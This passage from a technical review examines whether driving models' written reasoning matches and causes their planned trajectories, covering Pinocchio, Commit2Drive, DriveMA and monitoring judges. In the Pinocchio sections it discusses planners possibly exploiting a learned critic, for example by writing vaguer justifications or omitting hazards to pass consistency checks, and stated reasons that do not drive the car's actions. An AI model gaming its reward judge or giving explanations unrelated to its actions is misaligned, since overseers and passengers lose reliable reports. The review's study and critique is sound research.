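An image generator replaced the object with plausible background. Five people rated samples from three such tools on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers chose ObjectClear, which averaged 4.61. The other two averaged 3.65 and 3.40. ObjectClear also removes shadows, reflections and glare, which could otherwise reveal the missing object. The researchers then discarded scenes with obvious defects and scenes where the object or some trace of it was still visible, such as the red glare of a removed car's tail lights. They produced edited images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

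The models then wrote new text and computed new trajectories from the edited images. The new text never treated the erased object as still present. This is good evidence of grounding for the objects tested, but the selection of cases favours the models. Only objects that are really in the image can be outlined, so the test excludes cases where the original text described an object that the model had imagined. Unsupported claims were common in the texts from Alpamayo 1.5 that *Drive the Thoughts* collected.

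The new trajectory did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. When the researchers erased the truck, the text changed to a nudge to the left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected all the outputs by hand and give a few examples, but they don't report how many outputs had this problem or how far the trajectories moved. Such mismatches could therefore be common or rare.

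Some trajectories may keep slowing down after an object is erased because the model is continuing the car's recent motion. The researchers left this input unchanged, so if the car had started to brake for a truck, the input still showed it braking after the truck was erased.

They also don't report a control in which they erased an object the text had not mentioned. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of any change comes from removing the stated reason and how much from editing the images.

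### Left and right

In the third test, Manalu and colleagues took the original outputs in which the text described a movement to the left or right, and checked whether the trajectory ended on that side.

| Model and recordings | Endpoint on the stated side | Rate | Distance between median endpoints for "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% | Not reported |
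| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% | 0.01 m |
| R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% | 0.27 m |

ORION stated a direction too rarely for a result. The Alpamayo models did no better than a coin toss.

The navigation instruction could produce both AutoVLA's text and its steering, so the model's high rate doesn't show that the text guides the steering. Given "Turn Left", the model can write about a left turn and plan one without basing the plan on the text. For PhysicalAI-AV, the researchers had to derive these instructions themselves. If they took them from the recorded drive, the instructions also revealed which way the human driver went.

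The mistake edit offers a rough check. If AutoVLA's text decided the side, reversing it in the 202 DriveLM scenes would move each endpoint by about 7 m. Averaged over all 799 scenes, that would be

7.06 × 202/799 ≈ 1.8 m

On average, the mistake edit moved the endpoint only 0.39 m more than a paraphrase did. Some of the rewrites changed the speed instead of the direction, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the gap suggests that AutoVLA's driving, like ORION's in VLADriveBench, agrees closely with its stated reasons but depends little on them.

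R1's 48.8% seems to conflict with Mayumu and colleagues' result for nudges, small sideways movements that usually stay within the lane. They tested the same model on recordings from the same NVIDIA dataset and found 100% consistency for both nudges and lane-keeping. The lane-keeping result doesn't conflict with R1's, because the left-right test leaves out texts that don't state a direction. They published no rule for nudges, so their 100% may come from a check that hardly any trajectory could fail. The endpoint test may instead be too hard to pass.

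### A nudge on a bend

*Drive the Thoughts* includes a case that the endpoint test would probably get wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 stated a nudge to the left because of a trash bin, and its trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the direction the car was initially facing. But the lane itself curved to the right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car went from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, so it moved

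0.54 − (−0.96) = 1.50 m

to the left, as stated. Foutter and colleagues make the same point in their instructions for labelling driving data, which warn that a path on a curving road sweeps sideways even if the car only keeps its lane.

A nudge followed by a return to the lane is also a problem for the test. Suppose a car on a straight road moves 0.8 m to the left to pass a parked van and is back in the middle of its lane after five seconds. Whether the trajectory ends to the left or right of its starting point then depends on a few centimetres. If the car is already 0.8 m to the left when the model writes "nudge left", the trajectory ends to the right of its starting point, and the test counts a contradiction.

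Automated judges also make errors of this kind. *Drive the Thoughts* asked language models to compare text and trajectory in 100 outputs, of which people had judged 74 consistent and 26 inconsistent. With only the raw positions and speeds, Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, wrongly flagged 15 of the consistent outputs and caught 18 of the inconsistent ones. When it also had the car's distance from the lane centre, it wrongly flagged 4 and caught 21.

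Could bends alone explain a rate of about one half? Suppose that Alpamayo 1.5 always moved in the stated direction, but that in a share p of the scenes the curve of the road outweighed this movement, with curves to the left and right equally likely. The endpoint would be on the wrong side in half of those scenes, so the expected rate would be

1 − p/2

The 95% interval for 71 of 155 is roughly 38% to 54%. To bring the rate down to even 54%, the road would have to decide the side in 92% of scenes (p = 0.92). That is hard to believe, although returns to the lane would lower the share needed, so some of the contradictions are probably real. The people who judged the 100 outputs also had the video, so bends are unlikely to explain the 26 mismatches they found, though these included speed changes as well as sideways movements.

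The endpoint test may still be unfair to the Alpamayo models, even though AutoVLA scored 89.2% on the same set of recordings. AutoVLA stated a direction in fewer than half as many scenes as Alpamayo 1.5, and these may mostly have been turns at junctions. A turn moves the endpoint so far sideways that a slight bend in the road doesn't affect the result.

A fairer test of agreement would measure the car's distance from the lane centre along the whole trajectory and find the largest shift in the stated direction. This would handle bends and returns, but it requires a detailed map. Dependence is easier to test, because two trajectories from the same scene share the same road. Suppose R1's trajectory ends 5.4 m to the right after "nudge left", and 6.4 m to the right after the text is changed to "nudge right". The original output is a contradiction under the endpoint test, yet changing the text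 moved the endpoint 1 m to the right, which matches the new text. Manalu and colleagues could calculate this signed difference from the trajectories they already have.

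## Pinocchio: rewarding reasoning that supports the action

Manalu and colleagues tested models that were already trained, while Foutter and colleagues tried to train a planner to reason more faithfully. In July 2026 they introduced Pinocchio, a critic model that takes a planner's text and trajectory and estimates whether the steps fit together. These estimates serve as a reward in reinforcement learning.

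The Pinocchio paper calls reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose its action. For example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the planner's text justifies a lane change by noting that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed. This reasoning is functional if it leads to a better trajectory, but faithful only if the stated facts caused the lane change, so that the car would go straight on without the tree.

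Whether a model's text explains its driving is separate from whether the text improves its driving. Training on text helped ADAPT predict speed, although its control head never received the text. Alpamayo 1.5's text about imaginary speed bumps apparently explained part of its driving and made it worse.

### What a trajectory reward leaves out

A reward based on trajectory error uses only the planned positions. If a planner produces two outputs for one scene with the same accurate trajectory, but one of them describes a red light that isn't there, both get the same reward. GRPO then reinforces the whole of each output, including the description of the imaginary light. The text improves only as far as better text happens to accompany better trajectories.

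Foutter and colleagues first looked for this problem in Alpamayo. An annotator compared the model's text before and after reinforcement learning on 200 recorded events. The later version's advantage in sideways accuracy was most reliable where the annotator preferred its text. But it also had an advantage where neither text fitted the road and where the annotator preferred the earlier text. The six categories of events averaged only about 33 events each. Alpamayo's rewards may also have covered its reasoning, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of a trajectory reward.

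Training the paper's own planner on trajectory error alone reduced its average displacement error (ADE) on German roads from 6.12 to 4.17 m, but the share of scene descriptions that fitted the camera image rose only from 48.0% to 51.7%. The share of outputs in which the trajectory matched the stated decision rose from 60.1% to 73.6%, although the training did not reward this. This is probably because the trajectory and the decision both matched the human driver's behaviour more often after training.

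### Five checks on one trace

The planner writes a description of the scene, a justification for its next move, and a meta-action, which is a short decision from a fixed list. The meta-action has a speed part, such as "yield", and a steering part, such as "lane keeping". The planner then gives 24 future positions for the car, a quarter of a second apart.

Suppose that at the invented crossing, with the car moving at 8 m/s, the planner produces this trace:

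- Scene: "A straight street with a marked crossing. A pedestrian is stepping onto it from the right."
- Justification: "The pedestrian has priority, so the car slows down to let them cross."
- Meta-action: yield, lane keeping.
- Trajectory: 24 points, each 2 m beyond the last.

| Check | Question | Result for this trace |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Does the scene description fit the image? | Pass: the pedestrian and crossing are visible |
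| E2 | Does the scene description support the justification? | Pass: it mentions the pedestrian |
| E3 | Does the meta-action fit the justification? | Pass: yielding means giving way |
| E4 | Does the trajectory carry out the meta-action? | Fail: 2 m per quarter second is a steady 8 m/s |
| E5 | Does the trajectory do what the justification describes? | Fail: the car doesn't slow down |

E5 can catch contradictions that E3 and E4 miss, because a meta-action loses detail. "Yield" covers both slowing and stopping, so a trajectory in which the car only slows could pass E4 and still contradict a justification that describes a full stop.

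Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the verdicts that Pinocchio learned from. It received the camera image, a top-down plot of the trajectory and a chart of the planned speed. Its instructions avoid two problems with earlier agreement tests by allowing for bends in the road and letting a trajectory count as a stop if the car is still braking at the end.

The printed instructions for E2, however, differ from its definition. Gemini had to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the scene description. If the scene description omits a cyclist who is visible in the image, a justification based on that cyclist fails E2 as Foutter and colleagues define it but passes under Gemini's instructions. The E2 scores therefore appear to measure whether the justification fits the image, and they don't test the link between the first two reasoning steps.

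### How the critic learned

Pinocchio is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model. Its training data consisted of 40,000 traces, with 10,000 from each of four sources:

- Reasoning that Gemini had written for recorded human drives.
- The planner's own outputs before reinforcement learning.
- Traces in which the researchers had replaced one part with the same part of another trace.
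- Traces in which Gemini had deliberately introduced one subtle contradiction.

Gemini then judged every trace, including those it had written. Foutter and colleagues turned each trace into five training examples, one per check, and trained Pinocchio to output "consistent" or "inconsistent" for each.

On 250 held-out annotations, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 87%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on consistent and inconsistent cases, so a critic that approved everything would score 50%. It was best on E3 (94%) and worst on E1 (81%) and E2 (78%), which depend most on interpreting the image.

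These figures measure how well Pinocchio reproduces Gemini's verdicts. To test the verdicts themselves, four people judged 100 traces from the same dataset. Leaving out ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. People also found E1 hard. One annotator agreed with the other three only slightly more often than chance, while those three agreed well with each other.

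About half of these 100 traces presumably contained deliberate errors, since the researchers sampled evenly from a dataset that was half altered. A trajectory taken from another scene may be easier to recognise as wrong than a planner's ordinary mistakes. Foutter and colleagues do not report how often people agree with Gemini about the final planners, which could have learned to exploit the judge to earn reward.

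### From probabilities to a reward

For each check e, Pinocchio outputs a probability Pₑ that the two parts are consistent. The planner's total reward is

r = −ADE + Σₑ log Pₑ + r_format

where the last term is 1 for a correctly structured output and −10 otherwise. Because the reward adds logarithms, one very low probability can outweigh four good ones.

In the invented trace, suppose that the probabilities for E1 to E5 are 0.95, 0.90, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.05. Their logarithms add up to about −5.5. If the trajectory brakes for the pedestrian instead, and the probabilities for E4 and E5 rise to 0.95, the sum is about −0.3. The difference of 5.2 changes the total reward as much as 5.2 m of ADE would, so the braking trajectory would earn the higher reward even if the human driver had kept going and braking added 5 m of error. Foutter and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. Different weights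 would change how much error a given gain in consistency could offset.

A planner can satisfy the consistency term by changing either the trajectory or the text to match the other. In Action Dreaming, by contrast, the instruction is fixed and the trajectory has to follow it.

Foutter and colleagues took a planner that had already learned from Gemini's written reasoning and trained it with GRPO on about 100,000 US driving scenarios, with 16 outputs per scenario. They did not penalise the planner for drifting from its original behaviour, which makes it easier for training to find outputs that the critic wrongly approves.

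### Results in Germany and the United States

The main comparison used about 20,000 held-out scenarios from Germany. All the planners started from the same supervised version and differed in their reward. "All five" is the share of outputs that Gemini judged to pass every check.

| Reward after supervised training | ADE (m) | All five | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
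| ADE: trajectory error | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| VLM-Judge: similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| ADE-Reason: text raises the probability of the trajectory | 5.55 | 25.0% | 45.7% | 67.5% | 95.2% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
| ADE-Swap: trajectory less probable after other text | 4.20 | 43.9% | 55.6% | 75.5% | 95.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
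| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio's reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are in percentage points. Pinocchio scored 61.4%, compared with 57.5% for VLM-Judge, which Foutter and colleagues treat as the alignment baseline, and 43.4% for the trajectory-error baseline. The relative gains are about 7% and 41%. Pinocchio's gain over the supervised planner is 33.7 points.

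Pinocchio's planner passed all five checks in 64.8% of about 15,000 held-out US scenarios, compared with 62.4% for VLM-Judge, 47.4% for the trajectory-error baseline and 31.8% for the supervised planner. Pinocchio's lead over VLM-Judge was only 2.4 points on the kind of roads the planners had trained on.

Foutter and colleagues report that rewarding reasoning that supports the action increased trajectory error by about 5% in relative terms, but the increases calculated from their tables are somewhat smaller. ADE was 3.7% higher in Germany (4.32 against 4.17 m) and 3.0% higher in the United States (3.86 against 3.75 m) than with training on trajectory error alone. These increases are small compared with the 29% reduction from the supervised planner's error on German roads. However, all these results are open-loop.

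Even after this training, 38.6% of the German outputs failed at least one check. In 28.9% of all the German outputs, the trajectory contradicted the justification. A passenger relying on the planner's text would still often be wrong about what the car was about to do.

Pinocchio's lead over VLM-Judge comes entirely from E4 and E5, where the trajectory has to match the text. VLM-Judge did better on E1 and E2. It uses Qwen3-VL-4B, without further training, and NVIDIA's prompt to grade the planner's output from 0 to 5 against reference reasoning, so it is unlikely to penalise a mismatch between the planner's own text and trajectory. NVIDIA combined this kind of grade with a separate reward for agreement between the two, which the baseline leaves out. A planner trained with both rewards might have matched Pinocchio on E4 and E5, so the results don't show that Pinocchio improves on NVIDIA's full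 method.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the German lead of 3.9 points, which has a standard error of about half a point if Gemini judged all 20,000 scenarios. But Gemini judged only the first of three trials, and those trials appear to be repeated evaluations of a single trained planner. Another training run with the same reward might have produced a different score. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), a study of a model that decides when to speak in a group conversation, warns that with only one training run per reward, random variation can look like an effect of the reward.

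### Training towards Gemini's idea of consistency

Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and then graded the planner trained with Pinocchio. If Gemini consistently misses some kind of error, Pinocchio can learn to miss it too, the planner can exploit that, and the final evaluation will count the result as an improvement. The VLM-Judge baseline also learned from Gemini indirectly, through the reference reasoning, but its reward didn't imitate the verdicts used in the evaluation. A better comparison would have people, or an unrelated model, judge the finished planners.

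The clearest weakness of E5 is that, under Gemini's instructions, a justification passes if it makes no specific claim about the car's motion. For example, the planner could replace "the car slows down to let them cross" with "the car responds to the pedestrian at the crossing", which is compatible with braking, steering away or keeping a steady speed. Such vagueness could raise E5 without changing the trajectory. Foutter and colleagues do not report whether the justifications became vaguer during training.

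A trace can also pass by leaving something out. The E1 instructions tell Gemini to penalise a scene description that includes something false, but don't clearly require the description to include everything important. In the invented case, the planner could describe a straight street with a marked crossing without mentioning the pedestrian, justify a steady speed by the straight road, choose to maintain speed, and output the same 2 m steps. No part contradicts another or names anything absent from the image, so the trace could pass all five checks while the car drives towards the pedestrian. The trajectory-error term would discourage this in training if the human driver had braked, but the consistency score alone would not.

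Consistency rewards may also have side effects outside driving. *CausalDriveBench* reports that Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy on causal questions fell by 33.7 percentage points, and names its consistency reward as a probable cause. The paper suggests that the reward favours explanations of typical motion and discourages correct reasoning about unusual situations. Testing this hypothesis would require an experiment that removes only the consistency reward. The paper also infers Alpamayo 1.5's rewards from the earlier Alpamayo-R1 paper.

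### A consistent trace that causes nothing

Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't enough for faithfulness and define a stricter property. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the text, the trajectory should turn right, with no influence from the image that could keep the car in its lane. They consider this property impractical to optimise directly, so they use consistency as a substitute.

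Testing whether the text influences the trajectory is practical on a finished model, and Manalu and colleagues did so with four other models. Foutter and colleagues report no such test of their planner. Its higher consistency is therefore evidence of agreement and, through E1, partly of grounding, but it doesn't show that the text influences the trajectory.

They argue that passing the checks is at least necessary for faithfulness, assuming the checks make no mistakes. This seems too strong for E1, because text about an imaginary pedestrian fails E1 even if it made the car brake. The argument works only because their ideal of a faithful policy already requires each step to follow sensibly from the last.

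Two of their baselines come closer to rewarding a trajectory that depends on the text. ADE-Reason gives a reward when the planner's text makes its own trajectory more probable than the images alone do. ADE-Swap compares the trajectory's probability after the planner's own text with its probability after text that implies a different manoeuvre. Neither improved consistency much over training on trajectory error, and ADE-Reason's planner did worse than the supervised one. But consistency is the wrong measure for judging these baselines, because the ADE-Swap planner's trajectory may depend on its text more than the Pinocchio planner's does, and the results would not show it.

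ADE-Reason may also have failed because of its formula:

r = tanh(10 · [log p(a | o, z) − log p(a | o)])

Here o is the observation, z the text and a the trajectory. The tanh function levels off near 1, so if the text raises the log-probability by just 0.3, the reward is already tanh(3) ≈ 0.995. When almost every output for a scene gets nearly the same reward, GRPO gets little training signal. Mendi and Bent describe a related failure, in which GRPO can't correct a wrong decision because every sampled output makes it. They also warn that removing a model's reasoning can change its whole mode of operation, so any effect may not come from the reasoning's meaning. This concern applies to ADE-Reason but much less to ADE-Swap, which replaces one meaningful text with another.

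A Stanford student report by Pinocchio co-author Wang, *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, gives reason to doubt that the text had much influence to begin with. Wang used a planner that collaborators had trained with the same trace format. On 336 scenes where the planner produced a full trajectory both with and without reasoning, the ADE was 6.840 m with it and 6.841 m without. The reasoning made up about 5% of the text and image tokens available to the planner, and it mostly selected a manoeuvre without working out distances.

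This evidence is limited, because the prompts differed between the two conditions and two different trajectories can have the same error. The planner's errors also differ from those in the Pinocchio paper, so it may have been a different version. If the result applies to Pinocchio's planner, then Pinocchio started from a model whose reasoning had little effect on its trajectories, and the reward did not specifically encourage a larger effect.

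### Hazards added to ordinary scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare situations, where a planner can't rely on familiar patterns. They took 66 scenes from the German data and had Gemini add one hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. They ran each planner on the original and edited images, then had Gemini compare the outputs.

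Gemini gave separate scores from 0 to 2 for the text, the trajectory, and their consistency with each other and the hazard. Only a 2 counted as success. To score a 2, a trajectory had to change sensibly, for example by braking or steering away.

| Planner | Consistent response | Trajectory responds | Text responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 7.6% | 31.8% | 18.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.6% | 15.4% | 16.9% |
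| ADE | 4.5% | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| VLM-Judge | 4.5% | 21.2% | 9.1% |

In one scene with an added cyclist, the ADE planner's text called for slowing down, but its trajectory sped up. Alpamayo 1.5's text was about yielding, but its trajectory steered without braking. The Pinocchio planner's text called for slowing down, and its trajectory slowed down.

The Pinocchio planner responded consistently in only 5 of 66 scenes (7.6%), and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 3 of 65 (4.6%), with one scene apparently left unscored. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference of two scenes, which is far too small to establish an improvement. The Pinocchio planner has a larger lead in trajectory responses, with 21 scenes to Alpamayo's 10, but the two models differ in design and training, so the lead can't be attributed to the consistency reward. The ADE planner, whose trajectory responded in 16 scenes,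 is a fairer comparison.

This test adds to the five checks because it changes the scene and examines the effect on both outputs. It reverses the object-removal test by Manalu and colleagues and, like that test, measures grounding. However, a planner that ignored its text could still get a perfect score, because the painted hazard can affect the text and the trajectory separately. Foutter and colleagues nonetheless describe it as a direct test of causality.

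The results even suggest that this happens. The Pinocchio planner's text responded in 12 scenes and its trajectory in 21. If the two responses were unrelated, they would coincide in about

12 × 21/66 ≈ 3.8 scenes

which is close to the 5 scenes with a consistent response. (The comparison is rough, since Gemini scored consistency separately.) In at least nine scenes, the trajectory responded sensibly to a hazard although the text did not earn full marks for identifying it and stating a suitable reaction. Some of those texts may have been partly right, but the planner apparently has a way to react to what is in the image without first putting it into words.

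## Making the trajectory keep to the stated decision

Even with Pinocchio's reward, many trajectories contradicted the planner's written justification. Free-form text is hard to check against a trajectory, so other researchers have the model state a short decision, such as "slow down", which a simple program can compare with the planned speeds. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) also trains the planner to carry out several different decisions in the same scene.

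The starting point was MindDrive, a model for the CARLA simulator. Its language model picks one of seven speed tokens, such as "slow down" or "maintain moderate speed", and each token selects a different candidate trajectory. The choice made little difference, because all seven candidates amounted to the same manoeuvre on 86% of 3,434 recorded frames.

### From perception to a decision

In Commit2Drive, a program turns the output of a detection network into short sentences such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego." A small language model receives these sentences along with the camera images, the current speed and the navigation command. It outputs a decision for the car to stop, slow, keep its speed or accelerate, along with a number. The number is the stopping distance if the decision is to stop, and otherwise the speed to reach after three seconds. Zhang and colleagues call the decision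 and its number a commitment.

They use detections because a language model's own account of the scene can be less reliable. In ORION, the language model contradicted the detection network about hazards on 12.9% of the frames scored and was wrong in 84% of those disagreements.

Before the language model chooses a decision, a program removes some of the options. If the detections include a red light for the car's lane, the model can't choose to maintain speed or accelerate. The program also removes decisions that are impossible at the current speed. It has no similar rule for pedestrians or stop signs while the car is driving, so the language model has to account for them itself, and it can get this wrong.

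### From the decision to the trajectory

The decision reaches the planner as a vector:

z = E[d] + ψ(d, θ, v₀)

Here d is the decision, θ is its number, and v₀ is the current speed. E[d] is the learned vector for decision d, and ψ is a small network. The planner combines z with its own image features to compute the speeds along the path. Steering is separate and follows the navigation command.

A planner trained only on recorded drives could ignore z, just as SimLingo could have ignored its instructions. Zhang and colleagues also add alternative trajectories for each scene, but they pair them with the model's own decision instead of an outside instruction. A program keeps the expert's path and recalculates the speeds for each decision that the expert did not make. For a car moving at 8 m/s, as at the invented crossing, its formulas give:

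| Decision | Speed after 3 s | Distance covered in 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 m/s | 9.9 m |
| Slow | 5.6 m/s | 19.8 m |
| Keep speed | 8 m/s | 24.0 m |
| Accelerate | 9.5 m/s | 26.6 m |

The program discards any version that would hit a recorded road user or break its rules for red lights and stop signs. If a pedestrian were in the way, it would probably discard the last two rows. On average, 2.67 decisions per frame remain. Training penalises the planner when its trajectory differs from the version for the requested decision.

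Some parts of this chain are guaranteed by design. A program derives the decision labels from the recorded trajectories, so the two match. The red-light rule always applies, provided the detector finds the light. But the step from decision to trajectory is, in the researchers' words, "learned and not guaranteed". The researchers note that a program could check each plan before the car acts on it, but none of their results use such a check.

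### Agreement with the plan and with the drive

To measure agreement, Zhang and colleagues classify each trajectory by its final speed. Below 0.5 m/s, it counts as a stop. Otherwise, a drop of more than 1 m/s counts as slowing, a rise of more than 1 m/s as accelerating, and anything else as keeping speed. They compared the stated decision with the plan made at the same moment, then with what the car actually did over the next 2.5 seconds. These are the results on ten CARLA routes:

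| Model | Decision differs from the plan | Decision differs from the actual driving |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| SimLingo | 59.6% | 19.4% |
| Commit2Drive | 1.8% | 52.4% |

Commit2Drive's planned trajectories nearly always match its decisions and also depend on them. When the researchers forced a different decision on recorded frames, the trajectory followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive.

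MindDrive's mismatch rate may be somewhat inflated. In about three quarters of the mismatches across all its routes, MindDrive produced a "maintain speed" token but planned to accelerate. A car pulling away from a standstill could reasonably accelerate after "maintain moderate speed".

The last column is less favourable to Commit2Drive. More than half of the time, the car did not do what the model had just stated. The model makes a new decision at every step, so it can change from "slow" to "keep speed" before the car has lost 1 m/s. SimLingo's commentary often contradicted its current plan but was a much better guide to what the car did next. Zhang and colleagues leave the mismatch in Commit2Drive to future work.

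They also ran the text replacement test that SimLingo's developers had not reported. When they changed the commentary to state a different decision, SimLingo's trajectory carried out the new decision on an average of 32% of frames, compared with 94% to nearly 100% for explicit instructions to stop, slow down or speed up. The commentary still influences the plan, since trajectories after "accelerate" ended 3.1 m/s faster than those after "slow".

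### What the alternative trajectories add

Zhang and colleagues removed one component of Commit2Drive at a time, before any reinforcement learning:

| Version | Decision differs from the plan | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.0% | 76.5 |
| Decision passed as a plain index instead of z | 15.0% | 75.2 |
| No alternative trajectories | 25.0% | 73.6 |
| No penalties for departing from the decision | 8.0% | 75.6 |

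The alternative trajectories matter most. Without them, the decision still matched the plan on 75% of frames, but in a separate test on recorded frames, the trajectory followed every decision forced on it in only 32.4% of frames, compared with 99.0% for the full model. Much of the 75% agreement probably arose because the decision and the plan were based on the same scene, as with ORION in VLADriveBench.

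The effect on driving is harder to establish. After reinforcement learning, Commit2Drive scored 78.50 on the 220 Bench2Drive routes. MindDrive scored 73.24 when Zhang and colleagues ran it themselves, though its developers had reported 78.04. Repeated runs of MindDrive vary by about one point, and the only difference in the table clearly larger than that is the 2.9-point loss without alternative trajectories. SimLingo, which learned from a different dataset, scored 85.07 even though its plans often contradict its commentary.

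### Obeying a wrong decision

A planner that obeys its decisions will also obey the bad ones. One of the ablations measures this cost by counting how often planned trajectories collide with recorded road users:

| Planner | Collisions with the recorded decision | Collisions with a predicted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 0.50% | 1.31% |
| No alternative trajectories | 1.08% | 1.16% |

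With correct decisions, the obedient planner collides less than half as often as the other one, but this advantage disappears when the model has to predict the decisions. The difference between 1.31% and 1.16% may be noise, especially since the second planner comes from a single training run and an earlier version of the model made the predictions. The obedient planner's collision rate rises from 0.50% to 1.31%, a much larger difference that comes from the decisions alone. False text put Alpamayo 1.5 in similar danger in VLADriveBench.

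Zhang and colleagues also let two hand-written rules override the language model, one for red lights and one for imminent collisions. In one set of runs, the planner carried out 7,372 of the 7,375 decisions the rules issued. Yet the driving score on the ten test routes fell from 53.09 to 51.57. The experiment was only meant to show that the planner accepts decisions from another source, and ten routes are too few to judge the rules themselves.

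### DriveMA: rewarding the trajectory for matching

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMA*, also take their labels from the expert's later motion. DriveMA first writes a meta-action with one of four speed labels and one of ten steering labels, then gives the car's position at each of the next five seconds. Fixed thresholds determine the speed labels. For example, the expert "accelerates" if the slope of its speed is at least 0.429 m/s². When motion alone can't distinguish a turn from a lane change, a vision model chooses the label from a short list.

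After supervised training, the trajectory matched the meta-action in 91.3% of outputs. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only trajectory quality lowered this to 88.5%, and adding a reward for agreement raised it to 98.8%. As with Alpamayo-R1, this score uses the same rule as the agreement reward.

Unlike Pinocchio, DriveMA applies the agreement reward only to the trajectory part of the output. The stated decision, or meta-action, can receive a separate reward for matching the expert's. Training therefore pushes the trajectory towards the decision, and the model can't directly earn the agreement reward by changing its decision to suit a bad trajectory. Adding the agreement reward had only a small effect on driving. It raised a score based on people's ratings of trajectories from 8.009 to 8.052, but also increased the average displacement error (ADE) from 2.627 to 2.674 m.

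The check is coarser than the labels. It merges "left turn" and "left lane change" into "left", so DriveMA's output passes if the stated decision is a left lane change but the planned trajectory turns left into a side street. The check may also fail some correct outputs. "Lane follow" counts as going forward, but the published labelling rules put any path that bends more than 15 degrees to the left in a left-hand group. If the check groups paths the same way, an output with the decision "lane follow" and a trajectory that follows the lane round such a bend gets no credit for the steering.

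Zheng and colleagues tried a more detailed vocabulary by labelling shorter periods. One speed label for the whole five seconds allows four patterns, while one label per second produced 221 patterns in the training data. The finer labels reduced trajectory error when the model received the correct ones, but not when it had to predict them. The researchers therefore kept the single label, even though "decelerate" can then mean either easing off slightly or braking from 8 m/s to a standstill. DriveMA reserves "stop" for a car that barely moves during the whole period, whereas Commit2Drive would call that hard braking a stop.

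### Counterfactual VLA: revising the decision first

A wrong decision can mislead the planner, so it makes sense to check the decision before computing the trajectory. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this in *Counterfactual VLA*. The model writes meta-actions for successive parts of the next 6.4 seconds and can reason about what would happen if the car followed them. It then writes a revised set and computes the trajectory. In one example, the model notices a pedestrian crossing and revises its plan so that the car slows down and waits.

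Peng and colleagues found training examples by looking for scenes where supplying the correct meta-actions improved the trajectory. They then gave a larger model the expert's choice and had it explain why the original meta-actions were worse.

An experiment with the model before it learned to revise shows how much the trajectory depends on the meta-actions. When the researchers replaced its own meta-actions with the correct ones, the ADE of the best of six trajectories fell from 0.84 to 0.48 m. Revising them was less clearly useful:

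| When the model reasons | Share of scenes | Overlap with expert's meta-actions | ADE, best of six (m) | ADE, average of six (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it chooses to | 14.8% | 0.915, then 0.921 after revision | 0.765 | 1.561 |
| Never | 0% | 0.913 | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Always | 100% | 0.913, then 0.857 after revision | 0.932 | 2.114 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that selective reasoning works best. This is true when the model is scored on the best of its six trajectories, but on the average it does slightly better without reasoning. The average seems at least as relevant, because a car drives only one trajectory and there is no way to tell in advance which of the six is closest to the expert's. When the researchers forced the model to reason in every scene, its revisions made the meta-actions worse and the trajectory error rose sharply. Some of this may be because reasoning in easy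 scenes was unfamiliar to the model. None of the metrics measures whether the consequences described in the reasoning were realistic.

### Checking a sentence against a trajectory

A separate program can monitor for mismatches while the car drives, however the model was trained. *Drive the Thoughts* tested three such monitors on its 100 Alpamayo 1.5 outputs with reliable text, 26 of which were mismatches.

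The simplest monitor converts the text into manoeuvre labels using a dictionary of 200 phrases, and does the same for the trajectory using thresholds for speed, acceleration and curvature. It raises an alarm unless every stated manoeuvre appears in the trajectory in the same order. It caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matching outputs.

The other two monitors use an AI model as a judge. The judge receives the sentence and a table with the car's position, speed and acceleration every 0.8 seconds, then rates the match from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. One version also gives the judge the car's distance from the centre of its lane. To calculate this, the monitor takes all the routes that the car could follow on a detailed map and picks the one closest to the trajectory:

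route = argminⱼ Σₖ e²ₖ,ⱼ

where eₖ,ⱼ is the sideways distance between point k of the trajectory and route j.

| Judge | Caught / false alarms, without lane data | Caught / false alarms, with lane data | Typical time per check, with lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 / 28 | 23 / 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 / 16 | 21 / 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 / 15 | 21 / 4 | Not measured |
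| Jev 1.14 | 21 / 28 | 23 / 22 | 0.10 s |

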